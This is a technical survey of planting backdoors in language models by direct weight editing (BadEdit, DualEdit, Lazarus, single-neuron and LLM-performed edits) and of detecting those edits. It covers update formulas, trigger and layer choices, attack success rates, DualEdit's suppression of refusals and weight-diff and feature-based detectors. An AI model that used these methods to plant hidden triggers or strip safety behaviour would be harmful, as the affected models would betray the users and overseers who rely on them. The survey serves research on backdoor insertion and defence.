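Masiak and colleagues chose which parts of a language model could learn a backdoor, but training still set the weights. Model editing replaces training with a calculation, and whoever runs it picks the layers beforehand. Researchers developed it to correct facts in a model, such as which club a footballer plays for, and later used it to insert backdoors.

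### A weight matrix as a memory

An MLP layer works in two steps. The first turns the residual stream into a long vector of neuron activations, $k$. The second multiplies this vector by a matrix $W$ to get the layer's output:

$$v = Wk$$

Model editors treat $W$ as a memory that returns the value $v$ for the key $k$. In an example from *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), the key is the model's internal state for "CEO of Apple", and the value is the vector that leads the model to output "Tim Cook".

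One matrix can hold many such pairs. If the keys $k_1, k_2, \dots$ have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the matrix

$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top$$

returns exactly $v_j$ for the key $k_j$, because the product of $k_j$ with every other key is zero. Real keys overlap, so changing one pair disturbs the others, and an editing method has to keep that disturbance small.

### Changing one pair

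The editor first needs a key and a new value. The key $k^*$ comes from running the model on the input and reading the activations at the relevant word. To find the value $v^*$, the editor keeps all the weights fixed and searches for the layer output that makes the wanted answer most likely. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DualEdit*, write the remaining step as

$$\min_{\hat W}\ \lVert \hat W K_0 - V_0 \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat W k^* = v^*$$

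where $K_0$ and $V_0$ hold keys and values from ordinary text. The new matrix must return $v^*$ for the new key and change the ordinary pairs as little as possible. The solution, which comes from a 2022 fact-editing method called ROME, is

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk^*)\,(C^{-1}k^*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k^*)^\top k^*}, \qquad C = K_0K_0^\top$$

Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k^*$ gives $v^*$, as required. For any other key $k$, the output moves by a fraction of the same change:

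$$\frac{(C^{-1}k^*)^\top k}{(C^{-1}k^*)^\top k^*}$$

The matrix $C$ measures how heavily ordinary text uses each direction. Suppose there are only two directions, with weights 100 and 1, and the new key is $(1, 1)$. An ordinary key $(1, 0)$ then receives about 1% of the change, while a key $(0, 1)$ receives about 99%. The edit acts mostly along the direction that ordinary text rarely uses, so a rare word makes a good trigger.

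The formula changes only $W$, a weight matrix in one layer. Someone has to choose that layer before the calculation, and *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* points out that most editing methods still rely on a human researcher to do so. The edit adds the outer product of two vectors to $W$. These vectors usually have no zero entries, so nearly every weight in the matrix changes.

### How BadEdit inserts a trigger

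A fact has a fixed subject, but a trigger can appear in any text, and the model's internal state at the trigger depends on the words around it. One key isn't enough. Li and colleagues therefore computed a separate key and value from each of 15 poisoned examples. They also computed pairs from clean examples, so that the edit would reinforce the correct answers on ordinary text. With $b$ for backdoor and $c$ for clean, the change to layer $l$ is

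$$\Delta^l = R^l_b K_b^\top (C^l + K_bK_b^\top)^{-1} + R^l_c K_c^\top (C^l + K_cK_c^\top)^{-1}$$

where $R$ is the gap between the wanted values and the current ones. The attack spreads this gap over adjacent layers. With three layers, the first closes about a third of the gap, the second half of what remains, and the third the rest.

This formula trades off fitting the new pair against preserving the old ones, while ROME's formula fits the new pair exactly. For a single backdoor key, the trade-off yields only a share $s/(1+s)$ of the wanted change, where $s = k^\top C^{-1}k$. A key that resembles ordinary text has a small $s$, so the edit produces little of the wanted change.

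This may explain why common words made poor triggers. When Li and colleagues split the examples into two batches and edited GPT2-XL once per batch, the rare token "mb" worked on all the film reviews they tested, "love" on 5.7% and "beautiful" on none. With five batches, "love" reached 87% and "beautiful" 92%. In their view, common words are hard to tie to one output because the model has already learned them well and uses them in many contexts. When Jiang and colleagues used the exact formula, "love" was an effective trigger, but the model also gave the attacker's output far more often when the word was absent.

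### What BadEdit changed and how well it worked

Li and colleagues edited layers 15–17 of GPT2-XL (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) and layers 5–7 of GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion parameters). They took these layers from earlier work by Meng and colleagues, who had used a method called causal tracing to find the layers that matter most for recalling a fact, so the choice was not based on evidence about backdoors.

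The three edited matrices hold about 2% of the weights in GPT2-XL and 3% in GPT-J. The table gives the attack success rate right after the edit and again after further training on clean data. The clean data was the task's whole training set for the first two tasks and a general set of instructions for the other two.

| Task | GPT2-XL, after edit | GPT2-XL, after training | GPT-J, after edit | GPT-J, after training |
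|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89.3% |
| Topic of news articles | 99.95% | 99.9% | 100% | 85.1% |
| Completing a fact | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.97% | 99.9% |
| Opinion on a topic | 96.4% | 82.5% | 96.9% | 84.4% |

In the key-value view, clean training may leave the backdoor in place because it barely changes the matrix's response to the trigger's key $k^*$. One training step on ordinary text with key $k$ changes $W$ by $-\eta\, g\, k^\top$, where $g$ is the error signal at the layer's output and $\eta$ is the learning rate. This changes the response to $k^*$ by $-\eta\, g\,(k^\top k^*)$, which is close to zero if the two keys hardly overlap. Hong and colleagues silenced neurons on clean images for a similar reason. This is only a likely explanation, because Li and colleagues didn't measure the overlap and their further training changed the other layers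 too.

Clean performance on the two main models fell by less than 1%, but some of these tests were unlikely to show a large drop. Without examples in the prompt, the unedited GPT2-XL classified only 57.8% of film reviews correctly, not far above guessing. With a few examples, the model scored 86.1% both before and after the edit, which is better evidence that the edit preserved clean performance. On three other models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, the loss reached 3.2% in the worst case.

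The edit also ties the trigger to particular words more than to their meaning. In the sentiment task, the search for $v^*$ had used the label "Negative". When Li and colleagues replaced that label with "Bad", attack success without examples in the prompt fell to 61% in GPT2-XL and 58% in GPT-J.

### An uneven comparison with poisoning

Li and colleagues compared BadEdit with three ways of fine-tuning on poisoned data, and all three damaged the models badly. Ordinary fine-tuning in the style of BadNets reduced GPT2-XL's accuracy on news topics from 51.9% to 31.6%. But the fine-tuned models had only 15 training examples, and Li and colleagues suspect that they overfitted. Several of them scored exactly 50.92% on film reviews, which suggests that they gave every review the same label. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the insertion method from the effect of the amount of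 data.

Besides the 15 examples, BadEdit used 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text to compute the matrix $C$, which protects ordinary behaviour, and fine-tuning had no equivalent.

Li and colleagues then gave the fine-tuning methods the full set of 67,349 film reviews, half of them poisoned. Attack success rose above 99%, but performance on unrelated tasks still fell. On a set of conversational questions, GPT2-XL gave the exact answer 44.5% of the time before any attack, 44.3% after BadEdit, and 31.6% to 37.9% after fine-tuning. The full dataset removes the overfitting problem, but the drop may not come only from the backdoor, because heavy fine-tuning on a single classification task can make a model worse at other tasks even when the data is clean. A model fine-tuned on the same reviews without the poison would have shown how much of the damage came from the backdoor.

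### Twenty-one layers that work equally well

In another experiment, Li and colleagues made the edit at each layer of GPT2-XL in turn. Attack success on film reviews was close to 100% anywhere from layer 15 to layer 35, but notably lower in the first ten layers and the last five. Clean accuracy hardly changed at any layer. They present the wide choice of layers as an advantage for the attacker, who can hide the edit in many places. It also means that the layers from the fact-tracing study had no special importance, since layer 30 would have worked as well as layer 16.

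One of the fine-tuning methods trained only the first few layers of each model. With the full data, it reached 99.8% attack success for GPT2-XL on film reviews. Which layers can hold a backdoor therefore depends partly on how it is inserted, since the early layers held this one when training adjusted all their weights, but a calculated change to an MLP matrix there often failed.

The edited matrices also depend on the rest of the network. Earlier layers compute the key, and later layers turn the value into a word. The search for $v^*$ finds a vector that the unchanged later layers already respond to. Copying the edited matrices into a clean model transfers the whole backdoor, because no other weights differ. Ablating some of the later layers might also stop the backdoor, but Li and colleagues didn't test this.

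### What later editing changed

DualEdit is an attack on chat models trained to refuse harmful requests. Jiang and colleagues found that earlier edits often made these models begin to comply and then refuse partway through the answer. DualEdit picks a value that also makes refusals less likely. Averaged over three models and three sets of prompts, its attack success rate was 77%, compared with 58% for BadEdit. BadEdit had a far higher success rate in its original tests, where the models had no safety training.

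The location changed much less. DualEdit builds on ROME, so it inserts a single key-value pair into one matrix, with the key averaged over ten prompts. By default it edits layer 5 in all five models, which have 3 to 13 billion parameters and 28 to 40 layers. If a backdoor turns up at layer 5 in every one of these models, it is there because of this default setting.

The edit changed only one matrix, but it still hurt accuracy in some models. Across seven standard tests, average accuracy rose by 0.5 points in LLaMA-2-7B but fell by 1.9 points in LLaMA-3.1-8B and 3.0 in Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell by 7.1 points on the harder of two sets of science questions.

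Jiang and colleagues also measured how strongly the model attended to the trigger while writing its answer. This attention faded after the first few words with earlier editing methods but stayed higher throughout with DualEdit. The edit writes to the trigger's position, so attention heads must carry the information from there to each new word. The backdoor therefore probably relies on heads that the edit didn't change, although attention scores alone can't prove this.

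### Causal tracing

The choice of layers in BadEdit goes back to causal tracing, which estimates where a model holds information about a fact as it reads a prompt. The method has three steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record its internal states. The probability of "Seattle" was 92% in an example from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*.
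2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of "The Space Needle". The probability fell to 0.1%.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but copy the recorded states from a few adjacent layers back in at one word, and see how much of the probability returns.

For each layer, the tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

$$\mathrm{Tracing}_l = \frac{p_{\mathrm{restored},l} - p_{\mathrm{noisy}}}{p_{\mathrm{clean}} - p_{\mathrm{noisy}}}$$

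This is a denoising test of the kind Heimersheim and Nanda describe, so it measures sufficiency. On average, the effect is strongest in early to middle MLP layers at the last word of the subject. Designers of editing methods took this as a reason to edit there.

### Tracing doesn't predict where an edit will work

Hase and colleagues tested that reasoning one fact at a time. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and computed the tracing effect for each fact at each layer. Then they used ROME to replace each fact with a false one, trying the edit at nine layers. They measured an edit's success as the increase in the probability of the false answer, divided by the largest possible increase. If tracing shows where to edit, edits should work best at the layers where the tracing effect for that fact is high.

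They found that a larger tracing effect did not predict a more successful edit. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Tracing placed many facts outside the usual editing range, in layers 1–3 or 16–20, but ROME could still change them by editing layer 6. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6%.

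ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variation in its success probably comes from the gap between the last layer and the other eight. When nearly every edit works, there is little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing also added little for fine-tuning methods and for other tasks, where edit success varied more. Across all of them, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

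Hase and colleagues then changed the editing task to be more like tracing. Instead of inserting a false fact, they erased a fact, strengthened it, or made the model give the answer it gives when the subject is noisy. None of these changes restored the link. The relationship was strongest when they trained the model to give the correct answer despite a noisy subject, which is close to the tracing procedure, but even then tracing added only about 3 points. The main finding also held for GPT2-XL, a second dataset, and a localization method that sets internal states to zero.

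As a possible explanation, they suggest that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a strong enough change at one layer can override what the others contribute. But they note that swapping the layers of a transformer badly damages it, so where information enters the stream must matter to some extent.

### Later tests

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, repeated the comparison in models that fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the layers with strong tracing effects were also the best layers to edit, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was 0.33, because editing worked well over a much wider range of layers than the range with strong tracing effects.

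The 0.98 is compatible with Hase and colleagues' finding, because Park and Jo compared averages over many facts, and two averages can rise and fall together even if tracing one fact gives no clue about where to edit it. Their other checks show that the weak link in Dream isn't due to faulty localization, since tracing, a gradient-based method and ablation agreed closely in both models, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.98. The three methods could agree on where the model recalls a fact and still not identify the best layers for changing it.

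Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, found that the best layer to edit depends mainly on the model and hardly on the content of the edit. They searched every layer of GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B, using five datasets. Editing a single fixed layer usually worked almost as well as choosing the best layer for each item. The good layers overlapped between datasets, but their position differed between models.

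In this study, causal tracing was a mediocre but useful guide to which layer to edit. On biographical text in GPT-2 XL, edits at the layer chosen by tracing had a success score of 69%, compared with 83% at the best fixed layer. Tracing still did better than picking layers at random. A gradient-based method did better than tracing in most tests, but its average gain in overall score on GPT-2 XL was only 1.9%. Tracing can apparently find a reasonable layer for a model, even though it can't identify the right layer for a particular fact.

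### What an edit can show about a trained backdoor

Hase and colleagues studied short factual statements and two models of up to 6 billion parameters, and they warn against applying their conclusions too widely. Their result concerns facts learned in pretraining, and a trigger has no earlier fact to replace. Still, the layer sweep in BadEdit suggests the same is true of backdoors, since an attacker could choose any of 21 layers. A successful edit at layer 16 shows that the layer can hold the rule but, as with Qi and colleagues' randomly placed paths, not that poisoned training would have put the rule there.

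Wang and Veitch (2025) conclude in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* that a successful edit is little or no evidence that the edited location normally holds the behaviour. They adapted techniques for training models' behaviour to find the best possible edit to the internal states at a given location, and found that edits at random locations could work as well as training the whole model.

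In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) propose an explanation for the mismatch that Hase and colleagues found. An intervention can activate a dormant pathway, which is a set of directions in the model's internal state that normally has no effect on the output. The model then behaves as if someone had changed the feature under study. They link this to ROME-style edits. An edited backdoor could plausibly work the same way, because the search for $v^*$ can return any vector that produces the output, including one the model wouldn't normally use.

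None of these studies directly compares an edited backdoor with a trained one. Such a test would insert a backdoor with the same trigger into copies of one model, using poisoning for one copy and editing a different layer in each of the others, and then run the same ablations on every copy. If the trained copy depended on the same layers regardless of which layers were easiest to edit, that would be evidence about where training puts the backdoor.

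Tracing results did not help Hase and colleagues choose which layer to edit when they erased facts. A defender who locates a trained backdoor by tracing therefore can't assume that the same layer is the best place to remove it.

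## Language models backdoored through a few neurons

BadEdit rewrote whole weight matrices in layers that earlier research had singled out. Four papers from November 2026 describe edits that can be much smaller, down to a single neuron. In two of them, a general-purpose language model chose which weights to change. Several of these edits produce nearly the same behaviour, so they show how much the size of the edit can vary for similar backdoors.

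### One neuron for each token of the output

In most recent language models, an MLP neuron has three weight vectors, called gate, up and down. For an incoming state $h$, neuron $n$ has the activation

$$a_n(h) = \mathrm{silu}(w^g_n \cdot h)\,(w^u_n \cdot h)$$

and adds $a_n(h)\,w^d_n$ to the residual stream. The function silu is close to zero for strongly negative numbers and leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged. The gate vector therefore controls when the neuron is active, and the down vector controls what it writes.

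In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) present Lazarus, an attack that reuses a few neurons in the last MLP layer. (They are not the Zeng and colleagues who compared clean and poisoned Gemma models.) Each neuron promotes one token of a fixed output when the trigger is present, so a longer output takes more neurons. The tests used six neurons in Qwen3.6-27B and seven in Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model for command-line work. If Nemotron's residual stream has 4,096 numbers, as is common at this size, the seven neurons hold

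$$7 \times 3 \times 4{,}096 = 86{,}016$$

weights, about 0.001% of the model.

Lazarus uses "dormant" neurons, which can be switched off with hardly any change to the model's predictions on ordinary text. Low activity alone doesn't make a neuron dormant. Hong and colleagues' spare neurons in image classifiers met a similar test. Zeng and colleagues measure the change by KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical. They could switch off 128 neurons in the last layer of either model and keep the average divergence below 0.001.

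The table shows results for a trigger that appears in text the model reads or writes while working. The last column is the KL divergence between the clean and edited models on untriggered text.

| Model | Neurons edited | Training examples | Attack success rate | Change on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% | 0.0180 |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% | 0.0022 |
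| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% | 0.0026 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% | 0.0024 |

The edited models never produced the attacker's output in the untriggered transcripts. The researchers measured these rates on recorded transcripts by checking whether the model would predict each token of the output given the tokens before it. They mostly did not let the model write freely, where an early error could cause errors in the rest of the output.

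The clean Qwen3.6-27B solved 41 of 88 command-line tasks, and the version with this trigger solved 37. With one attempt per task, a gap of four could easily be chance. On competition mathematics problems, the triggered version's accuracy fell by 1.3 points for 2025 and did not fall for 2026.

### What the edit relies on

Zeng and colleagues prove that one neuron per output token is enough for a backdoor under certain conditions, mainly that a flat boundary separates the triggered states from all the ordinary ones. This is an upper bound, so a backdoor may need fewer neurons.

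Linear probes on the states that enter the last MLP layer could often distinguish triggered from untriggered text, so the earlier layers, which the edit does not change, already carry information about the trigger. A probe trained on text that stopped before the trigger still did better than chance, so some of the accuracy came from the surrounding text.

The separation was imperfect in practice. When the researchers calculated the new weights directly, the KL divergence on ordinary text was between 0.004 and 2.8, depending on the model and trigger. Briefly training the same neurons reduced it to 0.0024 or less, in one case by a factor of more than a thousand.

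That round of training also worked for Nemotron and Qwen when it began from the neurons' original weights, with attack success rates of 77.8% to 97.9% on new tasks. This amounts to poisoned training confined to neurons chosen in advance, as in BDefects4NN. Gradient descent can therefore put the backdoor in these neurons when it can update only their weights.

Each of the seven neurons supplies a different token, so removing any one should break the output, and ablating neurons one at a time should find all seven. These neurons are a natural target for fine-pruning because the attackers chose ones that ordinary text hardly needs. Zeng and colleagues leave open whether any particular pruning rule would remove the backdoor.

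### A single neuron or a whole matrix for the same task

*Autonomous Parameter Surgery* gave DeepSeek Flash, an inexpensive language model, the weights of a smaller model and a written description of a backdoor. DeepSeek Flash could run the smaller model and inspect its activations, but it had no gradients and no hint about which layer to change. The trigger, a section sign at the end of a prompt asking for a review's sentiment, had to turn positive verdicts negative, while similar strings, such as two section signs, had to leave the verdict unchanged.

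The editor ran 18 times, on three target models and two sets of reviews. On average, the attack succeeded 99.2% of the time on the type of review used for editing and 97.6% on the other type. Clean accuracy rose by 0.3 points. On similar strings, the worst increase in errors averaged 3.7 points.

In 17 of the 18 runs, the editor changed an entire output matrix in an MLP layer. In a run on SmolLM3-3B, it altered 22.47 million of the matrix's 22.54 million entries but changed the matrix's norm (its overall size) by only 0.54%, and the trigger worked every time on both sets of reviews. Among the runs the paper highlights, the smallest change in norm was 0.29%, in Llama-3.2-1B.

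Another run, with the same target model and reviews as that 0.29% edit, changed one neuron. This changed 6,144 of the model's 1.24 billion weights (0.0005%), which make up three vectors of 2,048 numbers. The attack succeeded 99.8% of the time on film reviews and 100% on business reviews, with no change in clean accuracy. The other two runs in this group averaged about 92% on business reviews.

Llama-3.2-1B's output matrix has 2,048 rows and 8,192 columns, so the dense edit changed about 2,700 times as many weights as the one-neuron edit. The editor, the target and the instructions were the same, so only the editor's choice of method can explain the difference.

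Counted another way, the two kinds of edit are much closer in size. A dense edit of this type adds an outer product of two vectors to the matrix. The size of SmolLM3-3B's matrix fits 2,048 rows and 11,008 columns, so the vectors have

$$2{,}048 + 11{,}008 = 13{,}056$$

numbers between them, and these determine all 22.5 million changes. The edit responds to one direction in the neurons' activity and writes one direction into the residual stream. A one-neuron edit does much the same, except that its direction coincides with a single neuron. Ablating neurons one at a time would easily find the one-neuron backdoor and might find nothing in the dense one, though the researchers didn't ablate either.

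### Why the edits end up in the last layer

The editor chose the final layer in 17 of 18 runs. The probing records suggest this is because the trigger is easier to tell apart from similar strings there. In one Llama run, the exact trigger stood out by a factor of 1.5 to 5 in the first layer and 60 in the last. The one run that didn't use the final layer edited the middle of Qwen3.5-0.8B. That edit changed the matrix by 7.56%, compared with 0.91% to 2.74% in the other Qwen runs, and lowered the model's score on school mathematics problems by 6.25 points.

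By contrast, BadEdit's edits worked notably worse in the last five layers of GPT2-XL. The prompts probably explain the difference. BadEdit writes at the trigger's position, which can be anywhere in the text, so later attention heads have to carry the signal to the answer. The section sign is always at the end, where the model produces its verdict, so the last layer can change the output directly. Lazarus also acts at the output position, using what earlier layers have gathered from the text.

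The final layer is therefore a convenient place for these edits, and the result is weak evidence of where poisoned training would put the same backdoor. The editor may also have learned from published work that late layers are easy to edit.

### The comparison with poisoned fine-tuning

*Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* sets a harder task for the editor, which could not run the target model. The researchers tried five general-purpose language models as editors on three targets: a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and Qwen2.5-0.5B, which sorted news articles into four topics. The trigger was a white square in the bottom-right corner of the image or one word added to the end of the article.

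The table compares edits by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the only editor that succeeded on all three targets, with ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned data. The first column gives clean accuracy before the attack. False triggers are untriggered inputs from other classes that the model puts in the attacker's class.

| Target, accuracy before | Method | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | False triggers | Weights changed |
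|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, fully fine-tuned, 94.79% | Poisoning | 94.02% | 100% | 1.25% | 493 million (99.84%) |
| | Edit | 94.50% | 100% | 0.95% | 119,300 (0.02%) |
| Qwen, tuned with LoRA, 95.35% | Poisoning | 94.86% | 100% | 0.38% | 478 million (96.66%) |
| | Edit | 95.16% | 100% | 0.48% | 564,740 (0.11%) |
| Digit network, 94.99% | Poisoning | 95.19% | 99.82% | 0.53% | 214,748 (91.33%) |
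| | Edit | 94.99% | 100% | 0.61% | 6 (under 0.01%) |
| ResNet-18, 91.96% | Poisoning | 90.67% | 94.58% | 1.82% | 11.2 million (over 99.99%) |
| | Edit | 90.53% | 100% | 1.76% | 83,407 (0.75%) |

The two methods differ by less than half a point in clean accuracy and by at most 0.3 points in false triggers, but their footprints differ by factors of about 130 to more than 35,000. Each row describes one model that an editor returned, so the table doesn't show how often a new request would succeed.

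The digit network probably needed only six changes because handwritten digits rarely reach the corner of the image, so the weights that read those pixels have little effect on ordinary classification. CIFAR-10 photographs fill the whole frame, so a trigger in the corner competes with normal content. The edit to ResNet-18 changed far more weights and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points.

### Why the number of changed weights overstates the backdoor

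Poisoned fine-tuning changes far more weights than the backdoor requires. Fine-tuning Qwen on clean news articles changed more than 99.99% of its weights, and clean training changed 90.3% of the weights in the digit network. Every change also counts equally, even one in the seventh decimal place.

A poisoned run continues to learn the ordinary task from its clean examples. Let $\theta^0$ be the weights at the start, $\theta^{P}$ the weights after poisoned fine-tuning, and $\theta^{C}$ the weights after the same fine-tuning without the poison. Then

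$$\theta^{P} - \theta^0 = (\theta^{C} - \theta^0) + (\theta^{P} - \theta^{C})$$

and only the second part is due to the poisoned examples. The study doesn't include this control, because its clean models are the starting points for the poisoned runs. Even the second part would be an overestimate because, as Warnecke and colleagues showed, a backdoor may need only a small fraction of the weights that training alters.

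The number of weights changed can be misleading for direct edits too. All five editors put a working backdoor into the digit network with the same clean accuracy and rate of false triggers, but Astra changed 6 weights while the others changed between 913 and 8,475. In Qwen, one editor changed 11.3 million weights and another 1.4 million, and neither produced a working backdoor. In ResNet-18, the successful edit with the fewest changes (29,769) did the most damage, lowering clean accuracy to 69.5% and raising false triggers to 24.4%.

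The study doesn't establish where any of the backdoors act. Its two case studies suggest that one edit relied on the trigger's position and that another was concentrated in the final attention module. Both edits were made with editors that failed on Qwen in the main comparison, and the researchers present these interpretations only as hypotheses.

### Three rows of Phi-2

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) tests one insertion procedure on 18 models with 124 million to 31 billion parameters. At each step, the procedure uses gradients to find the row of weights that most influences the target output, then changes that row. It falls between training and editing because it uses gradients to locate the changes but limits them to a few rows.

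The finished edit changed 6,092 of Phi-2's 2.78 billion parameters (0.0002%), all in the embedding and output matrices. The edited model produced a short marker when the trigger was present, but this was a single generation, so it doesn't give an attack success rate. On eight ordinary prompts, the edited model's top prediction matched the original's at every position. This is expected, because each row of an embedding matrix belongs to one token and changing it has no effect on text without that token.

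The same procedure badly damaged Phi-4-mini, even though it changed only 20 rows of one matrix. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 33 to 10,894.

The procedure produced the exact output in eight of the 18 models at its standard strength, and in two more at a greater strength. The failures don't mean that the other models are resistant, since three of four triggers worked in Gemma-2-2B in follow-up tests.

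Tanveer also counted rows made up mostly of tiny weights, a property he calls magnitude dormancy. By this measure, 37.5% of Gemma-2-2B's rows were dormant, compared with 0.34% of Llama-3.2-3B's, yet Llama was easier to backdoor with the first trigger. Small weights are therefore a poor guide to where a backdoor can go, which is one reason to define dormancy by the effect of ablation, as Lazarus does.

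The table sets the main edits side by side.

| Edit | Weights changed | Attack success | Ordinary behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazarus, Nemotron-Terminal-8B | About 86,000, in 7 neurons | 99.7% | KL divergence of 0.002 |
| One neuron, Llama-3.2-1B | 6,144 | 99.8% | Clean accuracy unchanged |
| Whole matrix, SmolLM3-3B | 22.47 million | 100% | Clean accuracy up 0.3 points on average over all 18 runs |
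| Astra's edit, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 119,300 | 100% | Clean accuracy 94.8% before, 94.5% after |
| Gradient-chosen rows, Phi-2 | 6,092 | One exact output | Same top predictions on eight prompts |

### Comparing a suspect model with its original

A defender who has the original weights can subtract them and look for rows that changed unusually much. If $d_r$ is the size of the change in row $r$, Tanveer flags rows where

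$$z_r = \frac{d_r - \mathrm{mean}(d)}{\mathrm{sd}(d)} > 3$$

This test flagged both altered matrices in Phi-2, with three outlying rows and a maximum score of 226.27.

If exactly one of $N$ rows differs from the original, that row's score is $\sqrt{N-1}$, whatever the size of the change. Phi-2's embedding matrix has 51,200 rows, so the score is $\sqrt{51{,}199} \approx 226.27$. A harmless change to one row would have received the same score. The test therefore detected that all the other rows were unchanged, which is a property of the insertion method.

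A spectral test, which measures how much of a matrix's change a single outer product can account for, flagged only one of the two matrices. A change to one row is always a single outer product, so the test should catch it. The measure was about 0.735 for the output matrix, so more than one of its rows must have changed, and it is probably the matrix the test missed. The measure was exactly 1 for Tanveer's ROME-style edit to GPT-2, as ROME's formula adds one outer product.

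Neither test shows that a backdoor exists. Altered versions of Qwen2.5-3B and a small DeepSeek model scored 105 and 92, but neither reproduced the attacker's output. Tanveer also compared three variants of Llama-3.2-3B. One had direct edits to three MLP matrices, one had learned a backdoor from poisoned data through LoRA, and one had harmless LoRA fine-tuning.

| Variant | Largest row score | Matrices changed | Share of weights in those matrices | Attacker's text in 39 sampled outputs |
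|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct edit | 20.4 | 3 | 2.35% | 0 |
| Poisoned training | 14.6 | 196 | 87.7% | 31 |
| Harmless training | 14.1 | 196 | 87.7% | Not reported |

The weight tests flagged all three. By these measures, the poisoned model looks almost the same as the harmless model, although the harmless one was trained on half as many examples. This is one case of each kind, but it shows that the tests can flag benign fine-tuning.

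### Looking for edits without the original

A defender often has only the suspect model. Zeng and colleagues collected 114 checkpoints (saved models) edited with Lazarus and 103 unedited public ones. They gave each checkpoint to two language models, which could inspect its weights and run it but weren't told the trigger or where to look.

| Auditor | Checkpoints | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
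|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 72.8% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1.0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 56.1% | 41.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 1.9% | 93.2% | 4.9% |

Astra never labeled a model clean, so a defender learns little from the absence of that label. Opus 5.5 labeled most clean models correctly but also labeled 47 edited models clean.

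The researchers also built a detector from five features of the last MLP layer. Three follow from the way Lazarus constructs its neurons, and two came from language models' attempts to spot the edits. The researchers fitted the detector on 151 checkpoints and tested it on the other 66, 35 of which were edited.

| Feature | Edited models caught | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gate and up vectors point the same way | 77.1% | 12.9% |
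| Down vector points towards one token | 77.1% | 9.7% |
| Down vector is unusually long | 71.4% | 16.1% |
| Combined length of the three vectors is unusual | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| All three lengths rank near the top or bottom | 85.7% | 32.3% |
| All five features | 91.4% | 9.7% |

The full detector caught 32 of 35 edited models and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones. At that rate, a website that screened 1,000 clean models would flag about 97 of them.

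The test is easier than it looks, because all 114 edited checkpoints come from three base models with two triggers each. The researchers split the checkpoints at random, so the detector was probably fitted on checkpoints very similar to those it was tested on. They acknowledge that they haven't tried the detector on other kinds of edit.

### Which signs could appear in trained backdoors

The gate and up vectors align because the formula behind Lazarus sets them equal, which ordinary training has no obvious reason to do. The untouched neighbouring rows and single outer products also result from how someone wrote the change. Poisoned training produces neither, because it changes nearly every weight.

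Unusual vector lengths are more likely to carry over. The size of what a neuron writes has an upper bound:

$$\lVert a_n(h)\,w^d_n \rVert \le \lVert w^g_n\rVert\,\lVert w^u_n\rVert\,\lVert w^d_n\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert^2$$

The combined-length feature adds the logarithms of the first three factors, so it measures how strongly a neuron could act. Channel-Lipschitz pruning uses a similar bound to find backdoor channels in poisoned image classifiers. A neuron that forces an output by itself must have a large bound, whether training or a formula set its weights.

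The bound is less useful when the backdoor depends on many neurons, as the larger blocks of planted neurons in BDefects4NN suggested. Clean language models also have neurons with extreme lengths, so this feature alone flagged 45% of the clean models.

A trained backdoor that always produces the same words and acts in a late MLP layer could have a down vector that points towards one token, but a backdoor like Gaperon's, which works through existing language heads, would not.

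Training on poisoned data seems to leave a trace that direct editing may not. Tanveer's poisoned model had seen the attacker's phrase many times in training and leaked it in 31 of 39 sampled outputs. The directly edited model had no poisoned examples to memorize, and its target never appeared. However, editing the embedding matrix gave a different result in the same probe, so the contrast may depend on which matrix the attacker changes.

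The poisoned and edited versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* share a trigger and a starting model. Running the five-feature detector on each pair would show which of the signs it detects come from the backdoor and which come from the edit.
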